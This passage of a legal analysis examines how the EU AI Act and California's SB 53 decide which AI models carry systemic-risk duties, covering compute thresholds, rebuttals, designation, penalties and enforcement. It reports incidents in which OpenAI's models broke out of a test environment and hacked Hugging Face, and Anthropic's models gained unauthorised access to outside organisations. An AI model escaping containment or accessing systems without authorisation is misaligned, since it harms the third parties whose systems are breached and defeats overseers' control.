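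Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the Commission's decision on a rebuttal. The procedure is also less detailed than the one for fines. Under the European Commission's regulation of July 2026, a provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the outside lawyers and technical experts it names can generally see the Commission's documents without redactions. The regulation applies only to evaluations and fines, so a provider defending a rebuttal is not entitled to either protection. It has to rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and general principles of EU law, which require adequate time to respond but set no minimum.

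Submitting a rebuttal does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it regards those duties as having applied since the model first had high-impact capabilities. For the Toronto company, that means since about 26 May, when the model's cumulative training compute passed 10^25 FLOP. If the company had waited for the decision before starting its risk assessment, it would have been in breach throughout that period. In practice, it should start even earlier, because the Commission expects providers to assess risks throughout a model's life, which it considers to begin with the large pre-training run.

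If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If that happens on 1 October, the company will have had the full duties for about 18 weeks, for a model that the Commission has judged did not belong in the class. The company could argue that the duties never applied, because a model without high-impact capabilities never met the condition in Article 51. The guidelines do not adopt that view, and the Act does not say when an acceptance takes effect. The point could matter if the Commission tried to fine a provider for not meeting the duties during those weeks.

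The company can reduce this burden by filing early. If it notifies the Commission on 15 March and the Commission accepts its rebuttal before 26 May, the duties never begin. But the early filing would have to rely on forecasts, because in March the company has trained only its small test models.

An acceptance is also provisional. The provider must notify the Commission again if it learns that any of the facts behind the decision will change substantially, or that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its acceptance. For example, if the Commission accepted the Toronto company's rebuttal based on a forecast score of 74%, and the company later raised the score to 90% with reinforcement learning, the company would have to notify the Commission again. Even if the facts stay the same, the Commission can still designate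 the model separately, using criteria that include its number of users.

### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

The presumption applies above a fixed amount of compute, 10^25 FLOP, but the level of capability it stands for rises as models improve. About 20 models appeared to exceed the threshold by early 2025, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months.

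As more models cross the threshold, the word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2) becomes harder to apply. If 60 models were above 10^25 FLOP and 10 of them were close to the best, the providers of the other 50 could all argue, with good evidence, that their models lack high-impact capabilities. Rebuttals would then succeed for most of the models that the law presumes to be covered, so successful rebuttals would no longer be exceptional.

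The Commission could respond by reading the exception narrowly, arguing that being behind the frontier is a fact about other companies' models and therefore not one of a model's own "specific characteristics". This would be hard to reconcile with its guidelines, in which the Commission commits to assessing whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification and accepts that a model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risk. On that reasoning, a provider that can document that its model is far behind the frontier should succeed, however many other providers could do the same.

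A provider whose model is closer to the best would have more trouble rebutting the presumption, since neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how far behind a model must be. The Toronto model's 74% against 92% looks like a clear difference, but a score of 85% might not. The plural "most advanced models" implies a group, but nobody has defined its lower limit. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, it becomes entirely unclear which models count as the most advanced when progress slows and many reach similar levels.

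The timing of the notification also disadvantages some providers. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models "at the time of notification", and the Toronto company has to notify in March. If it expects its model to match the best models of March, it has no grounds to rebut the presumption, even if competitors' models will be well ahead by the release in September. The company cannot delay the notification, because it would miss the two-week deadline.

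Models that fall behind later have no obvious way out of the class. Article 52(2) lets a provider present its arguments "with its notification" and does not mention a second attempt. Article 52(5) gives a right to ask for reassessment only to providers whose models the Commission has designated under Article 52(4), and the Toronto company's model would be covered through the presumption instead. The Commission could agree to look again, but the article does not oblige it to. Oddly, a provider whose model the Commission designated therefore has a clearer right to reassessment than one that notified on time.

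*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* raises the opposite worry, that if coverage depends on being among the most advanced, one company's new release can take another company's older model out of the class, even though the older model is as dangerous as before and may have just as many users. The paper calls this a "moving target problem" and suggests that the Act should define systemic risk separately from the thresholds that decide which models have extra duties. Under the Commission's current procedure, the problem is smaller than the paper implies, because a model above 10^25 stays covered until the Commission accepts a rebuttal. This protects the public from older models that remain risky, but it also keeps some mediocre models in the class.

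Raising the threshold would remove most of this tension. The European Commission notes in its questions and answers that it may update the figure so that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026, and the Commission had not committed to one.

### Notifications and rebuttals so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any individual notification or rebuttal, or of a Commission decision accepting or rejecting a rebuttal. Providers have almost certainly submitted some notifications, because the duty has applied since August 2025 and several large companies have released frontier models in the EU since then. The Commission confirms that the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models and has held technical discussions with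 them, but gives no names or numbers. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that in September the Commission would not comment on which versions of the leading companies' models were available in the EU.

The limited evidence suggests that the Commission had not formally rejected any rebuttal by late August. Borak (2026) described the Commission's information requests that month, sent to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as its first regulatory move under the Act. An earlier rejection would probably have counted as a regulatory move, although the Commission could have issued one without telling the press.

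Providers may have had little reason to contest the presumption. Until August 2026 the Commission could not fine anyone, so a formal exemption was less useful. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach in that period as very cooperative, and a company with doubts about its status could have raised them informally. The largest companies would gain little from exempting one older model while their newest ones remained covered. A smaller company with a single model just above the threshold would save more, but it would have to assemble detailed evidence that its product is well behind the competition, and it may not want such a document to exist while it is raising money.

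Outsiders may never learn how the Commission handles rebuttals. Article 52(6) requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The article does not require the Commission to disclose which providers contested their classification or why it accepted or rejected their arguments. A provider preparing a rebuttal may therefore have no earlier decisions to consult, even if the Commission has already ruled on a similar model.

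## How the Commission designates a model itself

The Commission can designate a model either because its provider failed to notify the Commission or because the model is comparable to the most advanced ones despite being below the compute threshold. The ground for designation determines when the provider's duties begin and whether the Commission can fine the provider for the period before the decision.

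### Two grounds for designation

Under Article 52(1), the Commission may designate a model with systemic risks if it becomes aware that the provider should have reported the model and did not. The decision confirms duties that the provider already had, which the Commission dates from the moment the model had high-impact capabilities. The Commission may also fine the provider for failing to notify it.

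Under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), the Commission may designate a model whose provider had nothing to report if the model matches the most advanced ones in what it can do or in its impact. The Commission judges this by the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The provider's duties then begin when the Commission informs it of the decision.

Suppose two companies sell models in the EU. The first trained its model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, crossed the threshold on 10 January and never notified the Commission. The second used 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission designates both models on 1 October. The first company has had the full duties since 10 January, so it may be fined both for failing to notify and for going almost nine months without a proper risk assessment. The second has those duties only from 1 October, so it can't be fined for the earlier period.

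A European Commission FAQ supports the second company's position. According to the FAQ, providers of models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations need not notify the Commission or meet the safety and security duties unless the Commission has designated their model.

The Act gives a company no transition period after the Commission designates its model. A company planning a training run above 10^25 FLOP has months to prepare, but a designated company may already have a finished product and no system for tracking incidents. It should get at least some warning, since the EU Charter gives it a right to be heard before an adverse decision. When the duties first applied in 2025, the Commission said it would treat companies that had signed the Code of Practice but not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith. The Commission could treat newly designated providers the same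 way, but the Act does not require it to.

### The Annex XIII criteria

Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the annex on the website of a firm that represents providers in the EU, sets out what the Commission must take into account. There are seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens
- the training compute, measured in FLOP or indicated by the estimated cost, time or energy use of training
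- the types of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- the model's reach, with a presumption of high impact on the EU market once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU
- the number of registered end users

The annex gives the criteria no weights and sets no minimum score. The European Commission's *Recital 111* says the decision should rest on an overall assessment of them. A model below 10^25 FLOP will often look unremarkable on size, data and compute, so the Commission would have to rely mostly on test results or the number of users. The Commission has said autonomy and tool use can be decisive, which matters for AI agents (programs that act with limited supervision to carry out tasks).

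The words "capabilities or an impact" in Article 51 suggest that the Commission could designate a model for its popularity alone. Suppose a company trains a mediocre model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and builds it into accounting software that 15,000 European businesses have registered to use. Annex XIII presumes that the model has a high impact on the market. But the Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, which this model lacks. The company would have a serious argument that reach alone cannot justify designation, although the drafters must have meant the user criteria to have some effect. Reach probably fits more naturally as supporting evidence in a close case, where a model is slightly less capable than the best models but has far more users.

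### A capable model below the threshold

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek made it by further training V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. The company reported pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold of 10^25. R1's additional training would have had to use about twice as much compute as V3's pre-training to reach the threshold, and DeepSeek reported using only a small fraction of that.

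If the Commission had assessed R1 that spring under its present powers, the evidence for designation would have been mixed. The parameter count and the amount of data were large. Compute and cost counted against designation, with DeepSeek putting the cost of training V3 at under $6 million. R1 handled only text, but the Commission's guidelines treat language as the modality that gives a model the widest range of abilities. DeepSeek reported scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks close to those of OpenAI's o1, then one of the most advanced models.

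R1's reach would have been hard to measure. Annex XIII counts registered users, but people can download an open-weight model's parameters without registering with its developer. DeepSeek could count the customers of its own app and paid service, but not the companies that ran R1 on their own computers or rented it from a cloud provider. Counting registered users therefore tends to understate the reach of open-weight models.

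The Commission would have had a good case for designating R1 in early 2025, based almost entirely on the benchmarks. By December 2026 the case would be weak, because the best models have moved far ahead of it.

Designating R1 would also have had limited effects. DeepSeek would have lost the open-source exemptions, including the one that spares foreign providers from appointing a representative in the EU, but it could not have recalled copies already downloaded. Because R1 was on the market before 2 August 2025, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to comply. The Commission acknowledges that this extra time can extend to a version released today under a new name, because later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model.

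For newer models, the Commission may not know which of the two grounds applies. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Developers ranked it above models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a blind coding leaderboard. A model of that size is almost certainly a mixture of experts, so its training compute can't be calculated from its total parameter count. If K3 uses 50 billion parameters per token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its pre-training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and any duties would start with a designation under Annex XIII. If it uses 100 billion per token and was trained on the same number of tokens, its pre-training took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Moonshot should have notified the Commission before offering the model in the EU.

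### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model under Annex XIII on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's 60 members, or at least 31, to support an alert. The panel then sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure interface.

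According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and identify a point of contact at the provider. The panel can include information it gathered itself.

The only alerts Article 52(4) mentions as a trigger for designation are those about a concrete risk. On a literal reading, an alert that a model belongs in the class would not count. This makes little practical difference, since the Commission could agree with such an alert and designate the model on its own initiative.

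The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but it may use its investigative powers after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states. An alert would still put pressure on the Commission, because if a model later caused serious harm, it would find it hard to explain why it had ignored a reasoned warning from at least 31 of its own experts.

The panel has had little time to use this power. The part of the Act containing Article 90 took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The panel had only recently held its first meeting by then, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

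### Finding a model that nobody reported

The Commission can easily find out that a model is on sale, but finding out how much compute the provider used is harder because the provider may be the only one with the records.

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand those records through a request for information. A company that hoped to stay unnoticed then risks a further fine under the Act if it ignores the request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

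The Office can also evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's July 2026 regulation, the decision demanding access sets a time limit and can require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, since the logs could reveal which tests the Office is running. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, and must check whether they have had recent contracts with the provider or its competitors.

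An evaluation measures what a model can do, so it is better suited to designation under Annex XIII than to proving that a provider missed a notification. With access to the parameters, evaluators could count them and see how many the model uses for each token, but not how many tokens the provider trained it on. The Office would still need the training records to establish that the model had crossed 10^25 floating-point operations.

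The Office opened three reporting channels in August. Anyone can use the complaint tool, but the European Commission describes it as a way to report providers of AI systems, meaning finished products, not providers of the underlying models. The second channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model. They may notice missing documentation but would rarely know how much compute the developer used. The third is for whistleblowers who work with a provider. It seems the most likely to expose a missed notification, since an engineer who worked on the training run may well know roughly how much compute it used. The Office has promised to keep reports confidential.

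A provider gains little by delaying notification. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for continuing conduct that period starts only when the conduct stops. Failing to notify probably counts as continuing conduct, so a provider that notifies three years late could still face a fine up to five years after notifying. A request for information restarts the five-year period, up to an overall limit of ten years.

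In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if a provider appears to have breached the Act. This gives it more power over a provider that hid a model above the threshold than over one whose small model turns out to be dangerous. The second provider has not breached the systemic-risk duties, because they did not yet apply to it, so the Commission would first have to designate the model or find a breach of the lighter duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

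Unreleased models are a harder case. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code. Anthropic said the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies and that the incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

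Whether the Commission can designate a model that a company uses only internally may depend on what the company uses it for. The Act's exclusion for research and prototyping ends once a model is placed on the market. The Commission considers that internal use places a model on the market if that use is essential for a product or service that the company provides to others in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. The designation power would therefore probably cover a model that runs part of the developer's service for European customers, but not one that the developer only tests in a laboratory.

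### The first requests and the people behind them

The AI Office's first formal requests, of 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission did not name the recipients, and its spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. The Commission does not appear to have said whether it asked about training compute. Mätzler takes the requests to mean that the Office now expects providers to have checked themselves whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

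The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore pay up to €600 million. A start-up with €50 million in turnover could still pay up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, so the maximum fine is proportionally much larger for a small developer than for a large one.

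Staffing may limit designations more than the law does. The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees when the enforcement powers took effect. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not seem to match its tasks. The Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to access some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog."

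A designation under Annex XIII needs more staff time than a notification does. When a provider notifies, it supplies the compute estimate, and the presumption applies by law. For a model below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the Office has to collect evidence on the criteria, compare the model with the best ones on the market, hear the provider and write a decision that can withstand a legal challenge. Thirty-six people could do this for a few important models a year, but hardly for every capable model below the threshold.

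### Reassessment and the public list

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment from six months after the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". A provider that thinks the decision was wrong from the start cannot repeat its earlier arguments and would have to go to court instead.

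The most obvious new reason a provider could give for reassessment is that competitors have released better models. This should count, but it may not be enough if the Commission relied partly on the model's reach, because a model can fall behind on benchmarks while gaining users. The Commission must take the request into account but only "may decide to reassess". If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

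Providers that the Commission designates for failing to notify have fewer options, because they have no right to ask for reassessment and never sent a notification in which they could have included a rebuttal. Before the Commission decides, they can still argue that the model presents no systemic risk. The Commission would probably also consider later evidence, since its FAQ allows providers that did notify to submit new information afterwards.

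As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have neither published the list of models that Article 52(6) requires nor announced any designation. Its web pages for Articles 51 and 52 link to the guidelines but not to a list.

Article 52(6) sets no deadline for the first list, so the Commission has not clearly broken the law. The lack of a published list is still hard to justify, since the AI Office already knew in August which providers to question about systemic risk. Trade secrets could be a reason to leave out a model that a company has reported to the Commission but not yet announced, but they are a poor reason to leave out one already on sale.

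Without a public list, a business that builds on a model trained with close to 10^25 FLOP has no official way to check whether the developer has the extra safety duties. A list would also help expose missed notifications, because competitors and former employees could see which models were not on it.

### Moving the threshold

The Commission can also change coverage for many models at once. Under Article 51(3), it "shall" amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, which lets it change specified parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to block the act and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can update the Annex XIII criteria in the same way.

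Reporting on the calls for an update in April 2026, Bertuzzi described the 10^25 threshold as an outdated figure from 2023 and an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market. He also noted the competing interest in legal predictability. A developer that has planned a training run and budgeted for compliance would not want the threshold to change every few months. No delegated act appears to have changed the figure since.

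One of the factors in Article 51(3), algorithmic improvements, could justify a lower threshold, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Lowering the threshold makes sense if the aim is to cover every model that can do a certain amount of harm. If the aim is to single out the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as long as their developers keep using more compute. The Act compares models with the most advanced ones, so the legal case for raising the threshold seems stronger, although raising it runs into the "moving target problem".

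The Commission could instead rely less on compute, since Article 51(3) also lets it add benchmarks and other indicators. It has commissioned research on the subject, and in October 2025 its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six outside studies, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities and a paper on reach as a criterion for systemic risk. A capability test would follow the wording of the Act more closely, but providers can calculate compute before they start training, whereas they can only forecast benchmark scores until the model exists. If notification depended on scores alone, the Commission would lose much of the early warning that the two-week rule provides.

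Raising the threshold would also shift work from providers to the AI Office. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California and New York, the provider of a new model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer have to notify the Commission or rebut a presumption. If that model still seemed as capable as the best models, the Office would have to gather the evidence and designate it under Annex XIII, and the provider's duties would start only when the provider learned of the decision. The Office would receive fewer notifications about models well behind the frontier, but it would need to watch models between the old and new thresholds more closely.

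## California: the developer decides whether it is covered

SB 53 does not require a developer to notify California when its model passes 10^26 operations. The developer decides whether it is covered by applying the law's definitions to its own training records and financial accounts. If it wrongly concludes that it is not covered, it violates the law when it fails to publish or file the required documents. SB 53 has no separate penalty for the misclassification.

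### Applying the definitions

Suppose a company in San Diego starts training a language model in March 2026 and plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Its revenue was $430 million in 2025 and will be $610 million in 2026.

The company must first decide whether its model is a foundation model. Under the statutory text in AGORA, a model must meet all three parts of that definition, including being designed for generality of output. A general language model plainly does. A company that used the same compute to train a model for forecasting the weather or predicting the shapes of proteins could argue that the model was not designed for generality, so the law does not cover it, however large it is. A model that only writes software is a harder case, because code can carry out almost any task.

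The San Diego company becomes a frontier developer in March, when training starts, because it already "intends to use" enough computing power. Intent can be hard to establish. A company might budget for 9 × 10^25 operations, with an option to add 3 × 10^25 if the early results are good. On the plain reading, it becomes a frontier developer when it decides to take up the option, so its budgets and emails could be more important evidence than its hardware logs. The definition also has no end date, so a company that "has trained" one frontier model remains a frontier developer even if all its later models are small.

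The last test is revenue. The company must add its affiliates' revenue for the preceding calendar year to its own. The San Diego company is a frontier developer throughout 2026 but, based on the 2025 total, not a large one. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. SB 53 gives it no time after that date to close its books or write a framework, so it has to prepare before then.

The statute refers to "gross revenues" without explaining how to count them. If customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud company that keeps $150 million, the developer's revenue is $600 million if it counts the full price, or $450 million if it counts only what it receives. The word "gross" favours the larger figure, but under ordinary accounting rules the answer depends on which of the two companies is really selling to the customer.

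An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. A start-up with $20 million in revenue is therefore a large frontier developer if its majority owner has $30 billion in revenue. It is less clear whether an investor with 40% of the shares and a veto over major decisions is an affiliate, because SB 53 does not define control. The legislature told courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help the state argue that such an investor is an affiliate. The developer could reply that one of those purposes was to spare smaller companies.

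The definition of a frontier developer does not mention California. California courts ordinarily presume that a state law does not apply to conduct entirely outside the state, so a foreign developer with no customers or operations there could use this presumption to dispute coverage. A developer that sells to Californians would find this much harder.

### Duties at each level

| | Frontier developer, revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
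|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new frontier model | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| False or misleading statements | Banned if about catastrophic risk | Also banned if about compliance with its own framework |
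| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; notice of rights to safety staff | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Frontier AI framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly |
| Risks from internal use of models | None | Send summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Penalties under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic facts are the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The San Diego company's report could fit on one page if it releases its model in September 2026, but if it releases a successor in February 2027, it will need a full framework and a summary of its risk assessments.

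Neither list includes training compute, so even a developer that accepts that it is covered never has to tell the public or the state how many operations it used. Its framework must address ten topics, including its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but does not have to explain how the developer decided that the law applies to it.

### What the statute leaves out

Under SB 53, no agency can declare a developer or a model covered. The law does not require developers to report that they are covered, and it creates no register of covered developers and no procedure for rebutting coverage. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries, but it can make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. The Department of Technology makes recommendations about the law's definitions. The Attorney General receives whistleblower reports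 and can sue.

The act provides no way for a developer that is unsure of its status to get a ruling in advance. It also does not require the developer to record or keep its compute calculation. The act's only record-keeping rule requires developers to keep any information they redact from their published documents for five years.

This design lets a developer classify itself without waiting for an official. The state would also learn little if companies had to file, because most are far above or below both thresholds. But the design limits what the state can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design and disclose their safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. The report lists which companies such policies should cover among California's early design choices, but companies give the state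 almost nothing to verify on that question.

### Signs that a developer considers itself covered

The clearest public sign that a developer considers itself covered is a framework it presents as its way of complying with SB 53. Anthropic published one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have also published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. California keeps no official list of covered developers, so there may be others.

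A published framework is weak evidence that a company considers itself covered unless the company connects it to SB 53, because many companies published theirs before the law existed. A group of developers had promised to do so at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Cohere, a Canadian developer, published a framework in 2025 although its models were almost certainly trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

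Transparency reports are ambiguous for a similar reason. A developer may include the required facts in a system card or model card, the technical documents that companies were already releasing with new models. A company that believes the law does not cover it can publish a card with the same facts, and it does not have to state in the card whether it did so voluntarily or because the law required it.

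The summaries of risks from internal use would be better evidence, since only large frontier developers have to send them. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to staff with a specific need to see them. From January 2027, the Office must report annually on incidents and the Attorney General on whistleblowers, but these reports will not help outsiders either, because both must be anonymised.

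Employees may learn more than the public does. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to notify staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents of their whistleblower rights, so a safety researcher who never receives the notice might ask why. The engineers who know the compute count may not be in that group, but California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 does not change, protects other employees.

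### How the Attorney General lost the power to redefine coverage

Earlier drafts would have given state officials more control over who was covered. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, from 2024, combined the same threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models that could update the bill's scope by regulation. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model, so developers would not have been the only ones checking. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that its focus on the largest models could create "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

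Newsom then convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. It advised lawmakers to keep the ability to change both the numbers and the metrics as the technology developed, and cited the EU's Annex XIII criteria and scientific panel as an example of this flexibility. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published the following month, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that drew on the report and expanded SB 53 to cover the largest AI companies.

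In that version, anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer". From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General could replace this definition by regulation and update it every year, according to the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The Attorney General had to consider comparable thresholds elsewhere, the views of interested parties, how simple the test was, whether developers could work out their status before training, and whether outsiders could verify it.

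This was still much less than the Commission's power to designate a model. The Attorney General could have rewritten the general test but not added a named company. The Attorney General also could not have extended the definition to developers with fewer resources or well behind the frontier. After finding that such developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would only have had to send the legislature a proposal. But within those limits, a regulation could have settled points that the statute now leaves open, such as whether synthetic data counts.

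The July version also required each large developer to publish an explanation of "how, if at all" it excluded some of its foundation models from its safety protocol on the ground that they posed no material catastrophic risk. The public would have seen part of the company's reasoning about which models needed safeguards. The final law drops this requirement and applies the framework only to models above the compute threshold, and developers do not have to identify the models they leave out.

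Amendments of 5 September 2025 removed the Attorney General's power and gave the Department of Technology the task of sending recommendations to the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this in its September analysis among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The amendments also:

- raised the revenue line from $100 million, which the committee had added in July, to $500 million
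- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- exempted good-faith statements from the ban on misleading ones
- dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030

The changes moved a company with $300 million in revenue from the full duties to the basic ones, but they also imposed the basic duties on a company with $50 million, which previously had none.

The July version was open to a reasonable objection because the official who brings the lawsuits would also have written the definition they depend on. The department that took over the task has no such conflict of interest, but it can only recommend changes to the definition. It must apply almost the same criteria as in the July bill, except that it must also align its recommendations with any federal definition consistent with the act's purposes.

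As of early December 2026, the California Department of Technology appears not to have issued a report on the definitions. When it asked for public input, it told respondents to leave out confidential and proprietary information and reserved the right to publish their answers under their names. Those terms were fair, but they probably kept developers from revealing how much compute they use or how they count it.

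### Penalties and false statements

The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. According to the law firm Steptoe, the act lets private parties sue only in whistleblower cases.

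Suppose the San Diego company miscounts its compute, concludes that it is outside the law, and releases two new frontier models in 2027. By the end of the year it has failed to publish one framework and two transparency reports and to send four quarterly summaries. If a court treats each of the seven missing documents as one violation, the maximum penalty is $7 million, a little over 1% of the company's 2026 revenue. Under the earlier cap it would have been $70 million. SB 53 does not define a violation, so the state could argue that there were more violations, for example by counting each month without a framework as one.

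A company that wrongly concludes the law doesn't cover it can't be liable for breaking the promises in its own framework, because it has none. It can still be liable for not having a framework, but that is a single missing document, and a company that published ambitious safeguards and repeatedly ignored them might face a larger claim. This gives a developer close to a threshold a reason to prefer an interpretation under which it isn't covered.

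Smaller frontier developers face none of these penalties, but their employees can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. The state might also sue these developers under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the Attorney General seek up to $2,500 per violation for unlawful business practices. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, which supports such a suit. The developer would answer that the legislature deliberately limited penalties to large companies and that the state should not be able to use another statute to get around that limit.

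It is less clear whether a company breaks the law by publicly denying that it is covered. The law bans false statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and it also bans large developers from making false statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. If a company announces that it used 8 × 10^25 operations when it used 1.2 × 10^26, it has made a false statement about compute. The state could argue that the announcement also misleads people about risk, because it suggests that the model is smaller than those the legislature was worried about, but this argument seems weak. A company that declares its models incapable of causing a catastrophe, and therefore outside the law, comes much closer to violating the ban.

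Even then, the state would first have to prove that the company was a frontier developer, because the ban applies to no one else. If the company had made an honest counting error, the good-faith exemption might also excuse the announcement, but not the missing transparency report.

### Allegations so far

As of early December 2026, the Attorney General does not appear to have announced any lawsuit under SB 53. No public allegation seems to have depended on whether a developer was covered, though two disputes have come close.

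In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the model had reached that level but OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

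Both sides argued about what OpenAI had promised. In principle, a company in this position could also accept that it is a large frontier developer but dispute that a particular model is covered. SB 53 requires a framework for a developer's frontier models, so the company could argue that the model was below 10^26 operations and that the statute did not require the company to apply its framework to it. Outsiders would struggle to rebut this, because the transparency report need not give the compute figure.

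The other dispute followed the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. The state concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI's size was not in doubt, so the question was whether the incident qualified. Under the act, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The July 2025 version of the bill would also have counted a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and the hack might well have met that test.

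### Proposals to change the law

The incident led to calls for a tougher law, including from OpenAI. The company had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

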